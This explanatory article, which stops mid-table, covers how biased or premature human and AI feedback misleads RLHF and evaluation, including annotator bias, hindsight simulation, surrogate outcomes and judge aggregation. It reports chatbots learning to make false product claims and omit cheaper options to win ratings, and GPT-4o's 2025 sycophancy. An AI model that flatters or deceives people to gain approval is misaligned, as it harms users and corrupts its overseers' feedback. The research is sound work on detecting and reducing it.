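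Shuffling the positions of replies doesn't remove length bias, because annotators can favor the longer reply on either side of the screen. Suppose they choose the longer of two equally good replies 60% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this is equivalent to adding 0.41 to the longer reply's reward. If the shorter reply is better by 0.30, unbiased annotators would choose it 57% of the time, but these annotators choose it only 47% of the time. Collecting more votes from annotators with the same bias makes the majority more likely to choose the worse reply. If the annotators were unbiased but 20% of their labels were flipped at random, the better reply would still win 54% of the time.

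A confident tone can work in the same way when annotators can't check a claim, and the size of the error then depends on what they know. A nurse may see through a confident but false statement about drug doses and still fall for one about tax law. Agreement with the user is another such feature. If a user states a false belief and the annotator shares it, the reply that goes along with the user wins. Wu cites 2026 work by Shapira, Benadé and Procaccia showing that RLHF can amplify this kind of flattery when annotators' choices contain the bias. (Models can also learn to persuade their evaluators outright.)

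It is hard to tell from a reward model alone how much of its preference for length comes from annotators. When Wu's smaller model was trained on the original labels, length and reward had a correlation of 0.16, which could reflect bias or the fact that longer replies are sometimes better. The correlation rose to 0.29 when 30% of the labels were swapped at random. When half were swapped, the labels no longer favoured long replies or any others, yet the model still tended to rank replies by length, with a rank correlation of 0.39. That tendency can't have come from the annotators, so it probably came from the network or the way it was trained.

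## Approval given before the consequences are known

A shopper asks a store's chatbot which of three televisions has 8K resolution, buys the one it names, and rates the conversation before the television arrives. If the rating is meant to measure how well the advice serves the shopper, it is only the shopper's prediction.

Nobody asks the shopper for a second rating, so the five stars stay in the training data even if the television turns out to have only 4K resolution. A model of the delay can't help because this label, unlike the provisional negatives in advertising, is never updated.

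This error also differs from an ordinary mistake, such as a tired annotator's slip, because the chatbot can cause it. The shopper predicts how good the TV will be from what the chatbot said, so a chatbot that says a cheap 4K TV is 8K raises the shopper's expectations and gets a higher rating. Training on these ratings can therefore teach the chatbot to make such false claims.

### Value foreseen and value in hindsight

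Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, put this distinction into mathematics. After the conversation, the user is in some internal state z, which includes their beliefs about the products. The world is in a state s, which includes the products' real features. The user then acts, and utility is the discounted sum of the rewards that follow. Let EU(s, z) be the expected utility when the world is in state s and the user leaves the conversation in state z. Then

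foresight value = average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from the user's beliefs given z,

hindsight value = average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from a separate model of the world.

The state z appears in both values because the chatbot's words affect what the user buys. In the foresight value, z also determines what the user expects the product to be like.

Suppose that, given the store's records, a television has a 30% chance of having 8K. Buying it is worth 1 to the shopper if it has 8K and −1 if it doesn't, and buying nothing is worth 0. If the chatbot says that the resolution is unknown, the shopper buys nothing, so the foresight and hindsight values are both 0. If the chatbot claims 8K and the shopper becomes 90% sure, the shopper buys. The foresight value, which uses the shopper's belief, is then 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, but the hindsight value, which uses the 30% chance, is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. A more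 convincing lie that makes the shopper 99% sure raises the foresight value to 0.98 and leaves the hindsight value at −0.4.

Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS) uses a language model to simulate the outcome of the user's decision, then shows the rater that outcome before asking for a judgement. The simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot claimed, so the chatbot gains nothing by making a product sound better than it is, unless the claim changes what the user does.

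That exception matters when the simulation is wrong. If the world model put the chance of 8K at 60%, a purchase would have a hindsight value of 0.2, and a false claim that led to one would score higher than the honest reply. Independence prevents the chatbot from raising the estimate to 90%, but the estimate of 60% can still be wrong.

The argument holds only if the world model gets its facts from somewhere other than the conversation, so Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out of the model's prompt. If the prompt included the claim about 8K and the model simulated an 8K television, the incentive to lie would return. The rater still reads the conversation, so a charming manner can still affect the rating.

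Raters also see only a limited stretch of the future. The paper proves that if they see N steps, the difference in value between two policies can be wrong by at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ),

where γ is again the discount factor. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, the limit is 2.2 after 20 steps and 0.09 after 50. The guarantee is therefore weak for advice whose harm arrives late, unless the simulation runs for a long time.

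### Simulated shopping, restaurants and courses

Liang and colleagues tested the method on chatbots that advise on shopping, restaurants and online courses. Each conversation offered three options, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot saw the full table of features, but the customer had to ask about them. The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, small open models from Meta, and Llama-3.1-70B served as the simulated customer, the rater and the world model. For each task, the simulated customer made 10,000 training comparisons between two stores' chatbots.

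True utility is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the purchase doesn't meet the customer's requirement. Otherwise it is the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. In one test conversation, two televisions with 8K cost $1,860 and $1,438, so buying the cheaper one scores 1 and buying the more expensive one scores 0.77.

The table gives shopping results for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction rescaled from −1 to 1. PPO trains the chatbot using a reward model's scores for new replies, as in standard RLHF, while DPO trains it directly on the comparisons. "Partial hindsight" means the rater learned only whether the purchased item met the requirement.

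| Training method and feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, partial hindsight from the 70B model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO, partial hindsight from the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO, immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, partial hindsight from the 70B model | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Under immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell. Only an unsuitable purchase has a true utility below zero, so an average of −0.71 means at least 71% of customers bought something that failed their requirement. The restaurant and course tasks showed the same pattern. PPO did more damage than DPO, perhaps because PPO keeps generating new replies during training and so has more chances to find claims that please the rater.

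Hindsight made the average utility positive, even when the chatbot's own small model simulated the outcomes, but an average of 0.18 is only a little better than never buying anything.

The researchers then recruited 200 people online for ten shopping scenarios. Half used a Llama-3-8B chatbot trained on immediate feedback, and the other half used one trained with partial hindsight. Participants rated the service after deciding what to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. The regret rate is based on buyers' choices to keep or return the product.

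| Measure | Immediate-feedback chatbot | Hindsight chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were nearly equal, so a company that collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot. This is the paper's strongest evidence because real people made the decisions. However, they were shopping to meet an assigned requirement, weren't spending their own money, and read replies that the chatbots had written in advance.

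All the training used simulated raters. To check them, the researchers asked 30 people to judge each of ten scenarios, and the majority agreed with the language model on all ten. With so few scenarios, the true rate of agreement could still be as low as about 74%, and a majority vote hides disagreement between individuals. The models are also small and old by current standards, and it is far easier to simulate whether a television has 8K than how advice about a marriage turns out.

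Partial hindsight still allows deception by omission. In a failure case from the paper, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The shop had two, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot trained with hindsight described the $950 model as the only suitable one. The customer bought it and it met the requirement, so the simulated outcome gave no reason to complain. The true utility was 770 / 950, or 0.81. A rater would have needed to see the other products to notice what the chatbot had left out.

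### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and three days later began withdrawing the update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Sycophancy here means agreeing with or praising users without good reason.

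The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI wrote that this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but that user feedback can favour agreeable replies. In its early assessment, several changes that had each looked beneficial alone had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. An earlier OpenAI post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said more bluntly that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback."

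Before launch, OpenAI tried the model on a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and launched the model because of the positive results. As in training, users gave their ratings and preferences before the consequences were known, so this feedback was poorly suited to reveal the timing problem.

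The episode is limited evidence about the effect of thumbs data, because OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and fresher data, and neither account describes a version trained without the thumbs signal. OpenAI said only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift.

OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. In a later post, it reported that it had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness. OpenAI did not explain in either statement how it measures what happens after a conversation.

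### When an early measure can stand for a late one

Medical researchers face the same difficulty when they can't wait for deaths in a trial. They instead measure a surrogate outcome, an early result such as blood pressure that is supposed to predict the later one. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a drug that was approved because it reduced ventricular arrhythmias, a type of irregular heartbeat associated with cardiac death. Later trials found that the drug significantly increased the risk of cardiac death, an example of what statisticians call the surrogate paradox.

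A correlation between the early and late measures doesn't prevent it. In this invented example, a company replaces a candid assistant with a flattering one:

| Users | Candid assistant | Flattering assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Approve of the advice | 60% | 90% |
| Benefit later, among those who approve | 80% | 55% |
| Benefit later, among those who don't | 30% | 20% |
| Benefit later, among all users | 60% | 51.5% |

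With either assistant, users who approve are much more likely to benefit than users who don't. With the candid assistant, 80% of users who approve benefit, as do 30% of those who don't. A company that applied these figures to the new approval rate of 90% would expect 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 30% = 75% of users to benefit, but the true figure falls to 51.5%.

That calculation is a simple version of the surrogate index, which uses past data to predict a late outcome from early ones and then compares the predictions for treated and untreated people. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the method's assumptions. Hidden differences between the two groups must not affect the comparison. Surrogacy requires that, among people with the same background and early outcomes, knowing who got the treatment does not improve the prediction of the late outcome. Comparability requires the relation between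 early and late outcomes to be the same in the past data as in the new experiment. The flattering assistant violates surrogacy because users who approve of it benefit 55% of the time instead of 80%.

Measuring more early outcomes can help, since together they may capture more of the treatment's effect. But *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that even if the early outcomes capture the whole effect, surrogacy can fail when a hidden factor influences both the early and the late outcomes. A product change might then raise short-term engagement and lower long-term retention.

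*Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2016) gives a numerical example of this kind, modelled on the heart drugs. In the example, the drug affects survival only through heart rhythm, and the hidden factor is the type of patient.

| Patient type | Share of patients | Regular rhythm without the drug | Regular rhythm with the drug | Survival if rhythm is irregular | Survival if rhythm is regular |
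|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on rhythm | 30% | 98% | 79% | 0% | 98% |
| Barely depends on rhythm | 70% | 2% | 99% | 98% | 99% |

The drug raises the share of patients with a regular heart rhythm from 31% to 93%, and a regular rhythm raises survival by 30 percentage points on average. But survival falls from 97.4% to 92.5%, because the drug disturbs the rhythm of some patients who need a regular one to survive, while the patients whose rhythm it corrects gain little from the change.

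Yin and colleagues derive a threshold, which can be calculated from the data, for the surrogate's average effect on the outcome. If the effect exceeds this threshold, a treatment that works only through the surrogate cannot do net harm. In the heart example, the threshold is 0.372 and the effect is only 0.301, so the data don't rule out harm.

*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives other conditions that are sufficient to avoid the paradox. A better surrogate value must go with a better outcome, the treatment must not worsen the surrogate's distribution, and treated people must do at least as well as untreated people with the same surrogate value. Both examples fail only the last condition. Among heart patients with an irregular rhythm, about 10% survive with the drug and 97% without it. Checking that condition requires late outcomes under the new treatment, which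 the surrogate was supposed to make unnecessary. For an AI assistant, each round of training is a new treatment, so a link between approval and benefit that held for last year's model may not hold for this year's.

Companies that run many experiments can use past ones to check how short-run results relate to long-run results. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) proposes learning this relationship across past experiments, which relaxes both the surrogacy and comparability assumptions. With 14 daily measurements per experiment, the method needs at least 14 completed experiments with known long-term results, and typically many more.

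### Asking again later

*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents BITE, a browser extension that prompts users to rate a chatbot conversation after it ends and again after a related event. If a user plans a trip with ChatGPT and later opens a booking confirmation in Gmail, the extension shows the old conversation and asks whether the user would now rate it differently.

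Eight people used the tool for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations and collected two trust ratings for 71 of them, on average 44 hours apart. Trust changed in 40 of these 71 conversations and fell in 32 of the 40. One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned that the policy no longer existed.

The fall in trust had a p-value of 0.045, which is weak evidence because the researchers tested five qualities. The later rating isn't necessarily correct either. Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge that some revisions may be due to hindsight bias, where people judge advice by how things turned out even if it was reasonable at the time. Being asked repeatedly may also have made participants more critical.

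Participants received between $40 and $100 each, or roughly $4.50 to $11 per pair of ratings, whereas Ghafouri and colleagues budgeted 50 cents per annotation for their consistency checks. More than 60% of the conversations never got a second rating, and the extension missed conversations on phones and consequences that left no trace in email. Linking advice to its results also requires private data. BITE kept browsing records on the user's computer and asked permission to share each event, but three of the eight participants still wanted finer control.

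In *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) want companies to offer an optional mode trained on delayed outcomes such as regret and progress towards a user's goals. They concede that these outcomes require follow-up and give a sparse, noisy signal. If better advice raised a well-being score by 0.05 standard deviations, a standard trial would need about 6,300 people in each group to detect the improvement reliably. Someone who discusses a job change in forty conversations and later regrets it also provides only one label for all forty. Companies that earn more when people use their assistants more also have a financial reason to keep optimising for immediate approval.

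Later ratings may not reveal a harm that users don't connect with the assistant. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,075 participants, one of which lasted three weeks. Over those weeks, users of a sycophantic assistant became nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family, and they reported less satisfaction with their real social interactions. When participants could choose between styles of reply, a majority preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel most understood. Such a user might well rate the assistant favourably in a follow-up, so a designer who cares about the user's friendships would have to ask about them directly.

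## Combining several judges into one label

A company that can't wait for outcomes can still ask more people to judge each case. Many labelling projects collect several labels per case and merge them into one, which reduces error when the judges make different mistakes but not when they all make the same one. For example, if a chatbot has convinced three shoppers that a television has 8K when it doesn't, all three will rate its advice highly.

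### Majority voting

Suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent. All three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as more such judges join, if each is right more than half the time.

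That condition has to hold within each true class. Wei and colleagues give the majority's error rate for any odd number of judges. For three judges who each miss a true positive with probability b, it is

b³ + 3b²(1 − b).

| Each judge misses | Majority of three misses | Majority of nine misses |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10.4% | 2.0% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 26.7% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 73.3% |

Majority voting therefore amplifies a shared tendency to miss positives. If three doctors each miss 60% of the sick and wrongly diagnose 5% of the healthy, each has a J of 0.35. A majority vote cuts the false positive rate to 0.7% but leaves J at about 0.35, because it misses more of the sick. If the hospital instead records a patient as ill when at least one doctor says so, it misses 22% of the sick and wrongly diagnoses 14% of the healthy, which raises J to 0.64. The best way to combine votes depends on the judges'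 error rates.

### Estimating each judge's errors

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed a way to estimate each judge's error rates when nobody knows the true labels. Each judge's error rates form a separate transition matrix. If we knew the true labels, we could count each judge's mistakes, and if we knew the error rates, we could calculate how likely each possible label is to be the true one. Expectation-maximisation (EM) starts from a guess and alternates between these two calculations until the estimates converge.

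*Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) includes a small data set that shows how this works. Three radiologists looked for thickening of the lining around the lungs in chest X-rays of 1,692 men from asbestos mines and mills. The last column of the table gives the result of the first round of EM.

| Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 | Men | First guess | Probability of thickening |
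|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | + | 34 | positive | over 99.9% |
| + | − | + | 19 | positive | 98% |
| + | + | − | 12 | positive | 90% |
| − | + | + | 11 | positive | 90% |
| + | − | − | 23 | negative | 10.5% |
| − | − | + | 21 | negative | 10.4% |
| − | + | − | 59 | negative | 2.2% |
| − | − | − | 1,513 | negative | 0.03% |

The first guess is the majority vote, which makes 76 men (4.5%) positive. Reader 1 missed 11 of the 76, a false negative rate of 14.5%, and marked 23 of the other 1,616 as positive, a false positive rate of 1.4%. The two rates are 25.0% and 3.7% for Reader 2, and 15.8% and 1.3% for Reader 3.

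These rates then give a probability for each pattern of votes. For a man whom only Reader 1 marked positive, the two possibilities are

- thickening, missed by Readers 2 and 3: 0.045 × 0.855 × 0.250 × 0.158 = 0.0015
- no thickening, and a false positive from Reader 1: 0.955 × 0.014 × 0.963 × 0.987 = 0.0129

so the probability of thickening is 0.0015 / 0.0144, or 10.5%. A man whom only Reader 2 marked positive has a probability of just 2.2%, because Reader 2 gives more false positives.

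The next round counts errors again, weighting each man by these probabilities. The 23 men whom only Reader 1 marked positive now count as 2.4 positives, and the expected total rises from 76 to 79.7. The estimated false negative rates rise to 17.4%, 29.7% and 18.8%. They keep rising in later rounds, towards the values that make the data most probable, which Walter and Irwig put at 23.5%, 35.6% and 25.1%. At those values, about 91 men have thickening. The majority vote had made the readers look too accurate because, whenever two of them missed a case, it counted both misses as correct and the third reader's correct answer as a mistake.

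Those final estimates are imprecise, with standard errors of 11 to 17 percentage points, because so few of the men were ill. More classes make the problem harder. Dawid and Skene had five anaesthetists rate patients' fitness for surgery on a four-point scale, which requires estimating 60 error rates.

### Why the method needs no true labels

If errors are independent, then among people with the same true label, one judge's vote gives no information about another's. Any further agreement between two judges must come from the true label. Let p be the true share of positives. The rate at which judges 1 and 2 both vote positive, minus the rate expected if their votes were unrelated, equals

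p(1 − p) × J₁ × J₂.

For the radiologists, this excess agreement is 0.0287 for Readers 1 and 3 and 0.0232 for Readers 2 and 3. Dividing the first by the second cancels everything except J₁ / J₂, which comes to 1.24. The votes alone thus show that Reader 1 conveys about a quarter more signal than Reader 2. The remaining information comes from how often all three agree.

Estimating the judges' error rates and the share of positives from one group of cases requires at least three judges. Three judges can produce eight patterns of votes, whose shares must add to one, so the data contain seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns: two error rates per judge and the share of positives. Two judges provide only three numbers for five unknowns.

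*Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) showed that two judges are enough if they judge two groups of people. The groups must have different shares of positives, each judge must have the same error rates in both groups, and the judges' errors must be independent. The data then contain six numbers for six unknowns. Two solutions still fit equally well, because swapping "ill" and "healthy" throughout turns one into the other. Researchers usually choose between them by assuming that J is positive.

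Hui and Walter applied this to two skin tests for tuberculosis, given to 555 people in a US school district and 1,322 in a sanatorium study. They estimated that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of infected people. Among 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by culture, the tests missed 3.0% and 3.3%. The match is encouraging, but these patients came from the same sanatorium study, and their culture results cannot be used to check the false positive rates.

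An AI team could apply two verifiers to the outputs of a weak model and a strong one, which would have different shares of correct answers. But each verifier's error rates would also have to be the same for both models, and they may not be. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier without an answer key that caught 68% of wrong answers from weaker models but only 17% from stronger ones.

### Judges who make the same mistakes

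Dawid and Skene's method goes wrong when judges' errors are correlated, because it treats all agreement as evidence of accuracy. Suppose half of all cases are positive. Judges 1 and 2 are wrong on the same 20% of cases, and judge 3 is independently wrong on 10%. The votes are perfectly consistent with judges 1 and 2 never being wrong. Judge 3 disagrees with them on 26% of cases, so the method estimates an error rate of 26% for judge 3, the most accurate of the three, and zero for the other two.

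Walter and Irwig note that shared errors between Readers 1 and 3 could also explain why Reader 2 looked worse. With three judges, there is no spare data to test for shared errors. Four judges provide 15 numbers for nine unknowns, which allows a test, but the test may miss real correlation between judges' errors.

The survey by Gupta and Joshi reports that nine leading AI judges carry about two effective votes, a figure from Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026). Kohli tested models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models' main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Each item had labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the majority label as the truth.

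The number of effective votes comes from a formula for survey samples:

k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and φ = 0.391, it gives 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

| Data set | Effective votes | Majority vote | Dawid and Skene | Best single judge | Majority if errors were independent |
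|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 70.7% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 77.6% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 89.5% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would produce less than one such item. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Using models from different companies barely helped. The correlation between judges' errors was about 0.44 for pairs from the same company and 0.39 for other pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46.

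Ambiguous items can't explain most of the correlation between the judges' errors. Some of the shared errors may not be real mistakes, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, and nine models that side with a minority of 45% would all be counted as wrong. But on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes. On RewardBench, where judges choose between two replies and one is known to be better, it had 1.99. Using the best single judge instead of voting is practical only if a team has some true labels with which to identify that judge.

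### Modelling the shared cause

If judges share errors because they all like long answers, a better model of their scores might include that preference. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) treats each judge's score as the result of the answer's true quality and hidden influences that affect several judges, such as length. The method looks for a few hidden factors that explain the correlations between the judges' scores. By default, it takes the factor that produces the strongest shared variation to be quality. If the judges responded more strongly to length than to quality, that rule would pick length. The researchers suggest using a small set of human ratings to guard against this mistake.

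They tested two versions on panels of 11 to 20 small models with up to 14 billion parameters each. The table shows accuracy on six data sets of human preferences and toxicity labels.

| Data set | Majority vote | Dawid and Skene | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 51.7% | 54.6% | 58.0% | 56.4% |
| CivilComments | 69.1% | 73.5% | 77.8% | 74.9% |
| PKU, better reply | 70.1% | 55.1% | 69.1% | 77.9% |
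| PKU, safer reply | 69.8% | 54.8% | 69.0% | 73.1% |
| SHP | 62.6% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 69.5% |
| Summaries | 60.0% | 70.5% | 69.5% | 81.4% |

CARE-Tensor beat both older methods on every data set. CARE-SVD beat CARE-Tensor on two data sets but lost to majority voting on three. A team without true labels couldn't tell which version to use. Dawid and Skene's method fell about 15 points below majority voting on the two PKU sets, so estimating judges' error rates from their votes can make the combined labels much worse.

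Gupta and Joshi contrast CARE's gains with Kohli's finding that better aggregation closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting. The results don't directly conflict. Kohli used larger models and did not run CARE. One correlation-based weighting closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a majority vote on AlphaNLI. Neither study used the combined labels to train a policy.

### Keeping the labels separate

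Merging also discards information. If two of three annotators call a comment toxic, a majority vote records "toxic", the same label as if all three had agreed. Training on all three labels instead lets the model learn a probability of about two-thirds for comments of that kind.

Wei and colleagues mathematically compared merging the labels with keeping them separate, for annotators with the same error rates and independent errors. Merging usually lowers the error rate, while separate labels give the model more data. They conclude that separate labels are preferable when the labels are very noisy or there are few per case. They base this on upper limits for each approach's error, and the approach with the lower limit won't always do better in practice. With ordinary training, their condition for preferring separate labels also becomes stricter as the number of cases grows, because more cases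 reduce the random variation anyway and the lower error rate of merged labels then matters more.

Separate labels also allow a designer to estimate the noise. Bucarelli, Purificato and colleagues, in *When Annotators Disagree*, a paper with several authors from Amazon, calculate the transition matrix from how often annotators choose each pair of labels. With two classes and the same error rate e for everybody, this reverses the earlier calculation of how often two judges disagree. If annotators disagree on a share d of cases, then

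e = (1 − √(1 − 2d)) / 2.

For more classes, the method takes the square root of a matrix of agreement rates, adjusted for how common each class is.

The method needs no verified examples, but all annotators must share one symmetric transition matrix, their errors must be independent, and the designer must know the true share of each class. Classes that people confuse must also be equally common. Two doctors with the error rates from the earlier hospital example (a = 0.05, b = 0.40) would disagree on 13.4% of patients. From this, the formula would give an error rate of 7.2% for both sick and healthy patients, hiding the fact that the doctors miss 40% of the sick.

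### Programs as judges

In weak supervision, the judges are programs called labelling functions. A designer writes each one as a rule that labels a case or abstains. A statistical model estimates the rules' accuracy from their agreement with one another, much as Dawid and Skene did for human judges, and combines their outputs into training labels.

*SALUS* (Zhou, Colaco and colleagues, 2026) used this to find mistakes in BIRD, a benchmark that tests whether AI systems can turn questions into database queries. The benchmark's answers were in doubt, so there were no reliable labels to train on. Several language models each wrote a query for every question. Labelling functions compared the results and structure of these queries with the official answer, and checked the official answer against the question's wording, for example whether a "how many" question led to a count. A second stage then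 trained on the cases with the clearest combined votes and learned which language model to trust on each type of query.

On 298 hand-checked tasks, SALUS had an F1 score of 0.919, which combines the share of flagged errors that are real with the share of real errors that are flagged. A majority vote of four language models scored 0.890, so the more elaborate method added little. To explain why agreement is informative, the researchers calculate that if four models were each right 65% of the time and their errors were independent, all four would be wrong together at most 1.5% of the time. Kohli's results suggest the real figure is higher.

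SALUS estimates that 37% of the official answers in BIRD's development set are wrong, which is consistent with the 34% the researchers found by manually checking 200 random tasks. Other audits of BIRD and a similar benchmark found error rates from 7% to over 50%, partly because they defined errors differently.

### When people want different things

All these methods assume that each case has one true label. That is reasonable when the question is whether an X-ray shows thickening, but two careful people may disagree about whether a joke is offensive because they have different values. If three annotators accept a certain kind of joke and two consistently object, Dawid and Skene's method will usually treat the majority's view as the truth and give the other two high error rates, even if they labelled carefully.

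*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) examines how RLHF handles such disagreement. It uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the training data, including who made the choice and which instructions they followed. It proves that when there is hidden context, ordinary preference learning ranks replies by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others.

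Suppose 60 annotators rank three replies A, B, C, and 40 rank them B, C, A. If every pair appears equally often in the data, the replies win the following shares of their comparisons:

| Reply | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | | 20% |

The reward model ranks B first, although 60% of annotators prefer A to B. Without reply C in the data, it would rank A first, so the ranking depends on which other replies the designer included. Annotators also have a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% who prefer A claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40%, C's would rise to 50%, and A would win.

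Borda count also ignores how strongly people feel. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators slightly prefer a blunt reply to a gentle one, valuing them at 1.0 and 0.9, while the other 40 find the blunt reply useless and the gentle one ideal, valuing them at 0 and 1.0. The blunt reply wins 60% of comparisons, but its average value is 0.60, against 0.94 for the gentle one. Comparisons alone can't show this difference, because a slight preference and a strong one each count as one vote.

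Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which estimates a range of scores for each reply instead of one number. A wide range signals that hidden context matters, and a cautious designer can favour replies that score acceptably even at the low end. In their experiments, this made language models less vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around safety training. The method reveals disagreement, but the designer still has to decide how much weight to give each group's preferences.

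Other designers train on the share of annotators who chose each label, or fit a model to each annotator, as PluriHarms does for harm scores. The share alone doesn't show whether annotators firmly disagree or waver in their own answers, so a designer who uses it still needs to repeat some questions to the same annotators.

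## Estimating error rates when the truth is not recorded

When several judges label the same case, their agreement gives some information about their error rates. But most training sets have only one label per case, such as one diagnosis in each file or one verdict on each answer. To estimate a and b from single labels, a designer must either assume something about the cases or check some of them.

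### Why the labels alone are not enough

Suppose a hospital has three kinds of patient, and enough files on each that chance hardly affects the shares of positive diagnoses. The table shows three explanations for the same files, each applying the relation between true and observed probability with different error rates.

| Share of positive diagnoses | True share if a = 0, b = 0 | True share if a = 0.05, b = 0.40 | True share if a = 0.10, b = 0.20 |
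|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5% | 10.5% | 10% | 0.7% |
| 32.5% | 32.5% | 50% | 32.1% |
| 54.5% | 54.5% | 90% | 63.6% |

In the first explanation, the doctors never make mistakes, but the patients' features predict the disease poorly. In the second, the features predict it well, but the doctors miss 40% of the sick. Both explanations fit the files perfectly, and more files would not help us choose between them. Statisticians say the error rates are not identifiable.

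Under class-dependent noise, the observed probability must lie between a and 1 − b. In these files, a is therefore at most 0.105 and b at most 0.455, but any pair of rates within those limits is possible.

### Anchor points

A common solution is to assume that each class has some cases, called anchor points, whose features make it certain that they belong to it. If a patient is certain to be ill, every negative diagnosis is a mistake, so the observed probability of a positive diagnosis is 1 − b, where b is the probability that an ill patient is diagnosed as healthy. If a patient is certain to be healthy, the observed probability of a positive diagnosis is a, the probability that a healthy patient is diagnosed as ill.

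The standard estimator trains a model on the observed labels. For each class, it picks the case with the highest predicted probability of that label and uses the model's predictions for that case as that class's row of the transition matrix. If the highest predicted probability of a positive diagnosis is 0.60, the estimate of b is 0.40.

The estimate depends on a single prediction, and the highest of thousands of predictions is often one that is too high by chance. De Juan and colleagues also point out that predicted probabilities are hard to get right at any single point. With n cases and d features, the best possible error shrinks in proportion to

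n^(−α / (2α + d)),

where α measures how smoothly the probability varies with the features. With α = 1 and ten features, halving the error takes 4,096 times as many cases. Halving the error of an ordinary average takes four times as many.

### Counting labels among the surest cases

De Juan and colleagues therefore replace the single prediction with a count over a group of cases. For the positive class, the method works like this:

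1. Split the files into two halves. On the first half, train a model to score how likely each patient is to have a positive diagnosis.
2. Rank the patients in the second half by score. Accept the highest-scoring ones down to some cut-off, but never fewer than a fixed minimum.
3. Choose the cut-off that gives the accepted group the highest share of positive diagnoses.
4. Count the diagnoses in that group. The share of negative ones is the estimate of b.

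Repeating this for the negative class gives *a*. The technique comes from selective classification, in which a model may decline to classify a case. The scores only need to rank patients correctly, which is easier than predicting exact probabilities.

The minimum controls a trade-off between bias and variance. The table shows this trade-off at three fixed cut-offs, assuming that the second half has 10,000 patients, the true b is 0.40, and the accepted patients become less certain as the group grows.

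| Patients accepted | Share who are really ill | Expected estimate of b | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99% | 0.41 | 0.11 |
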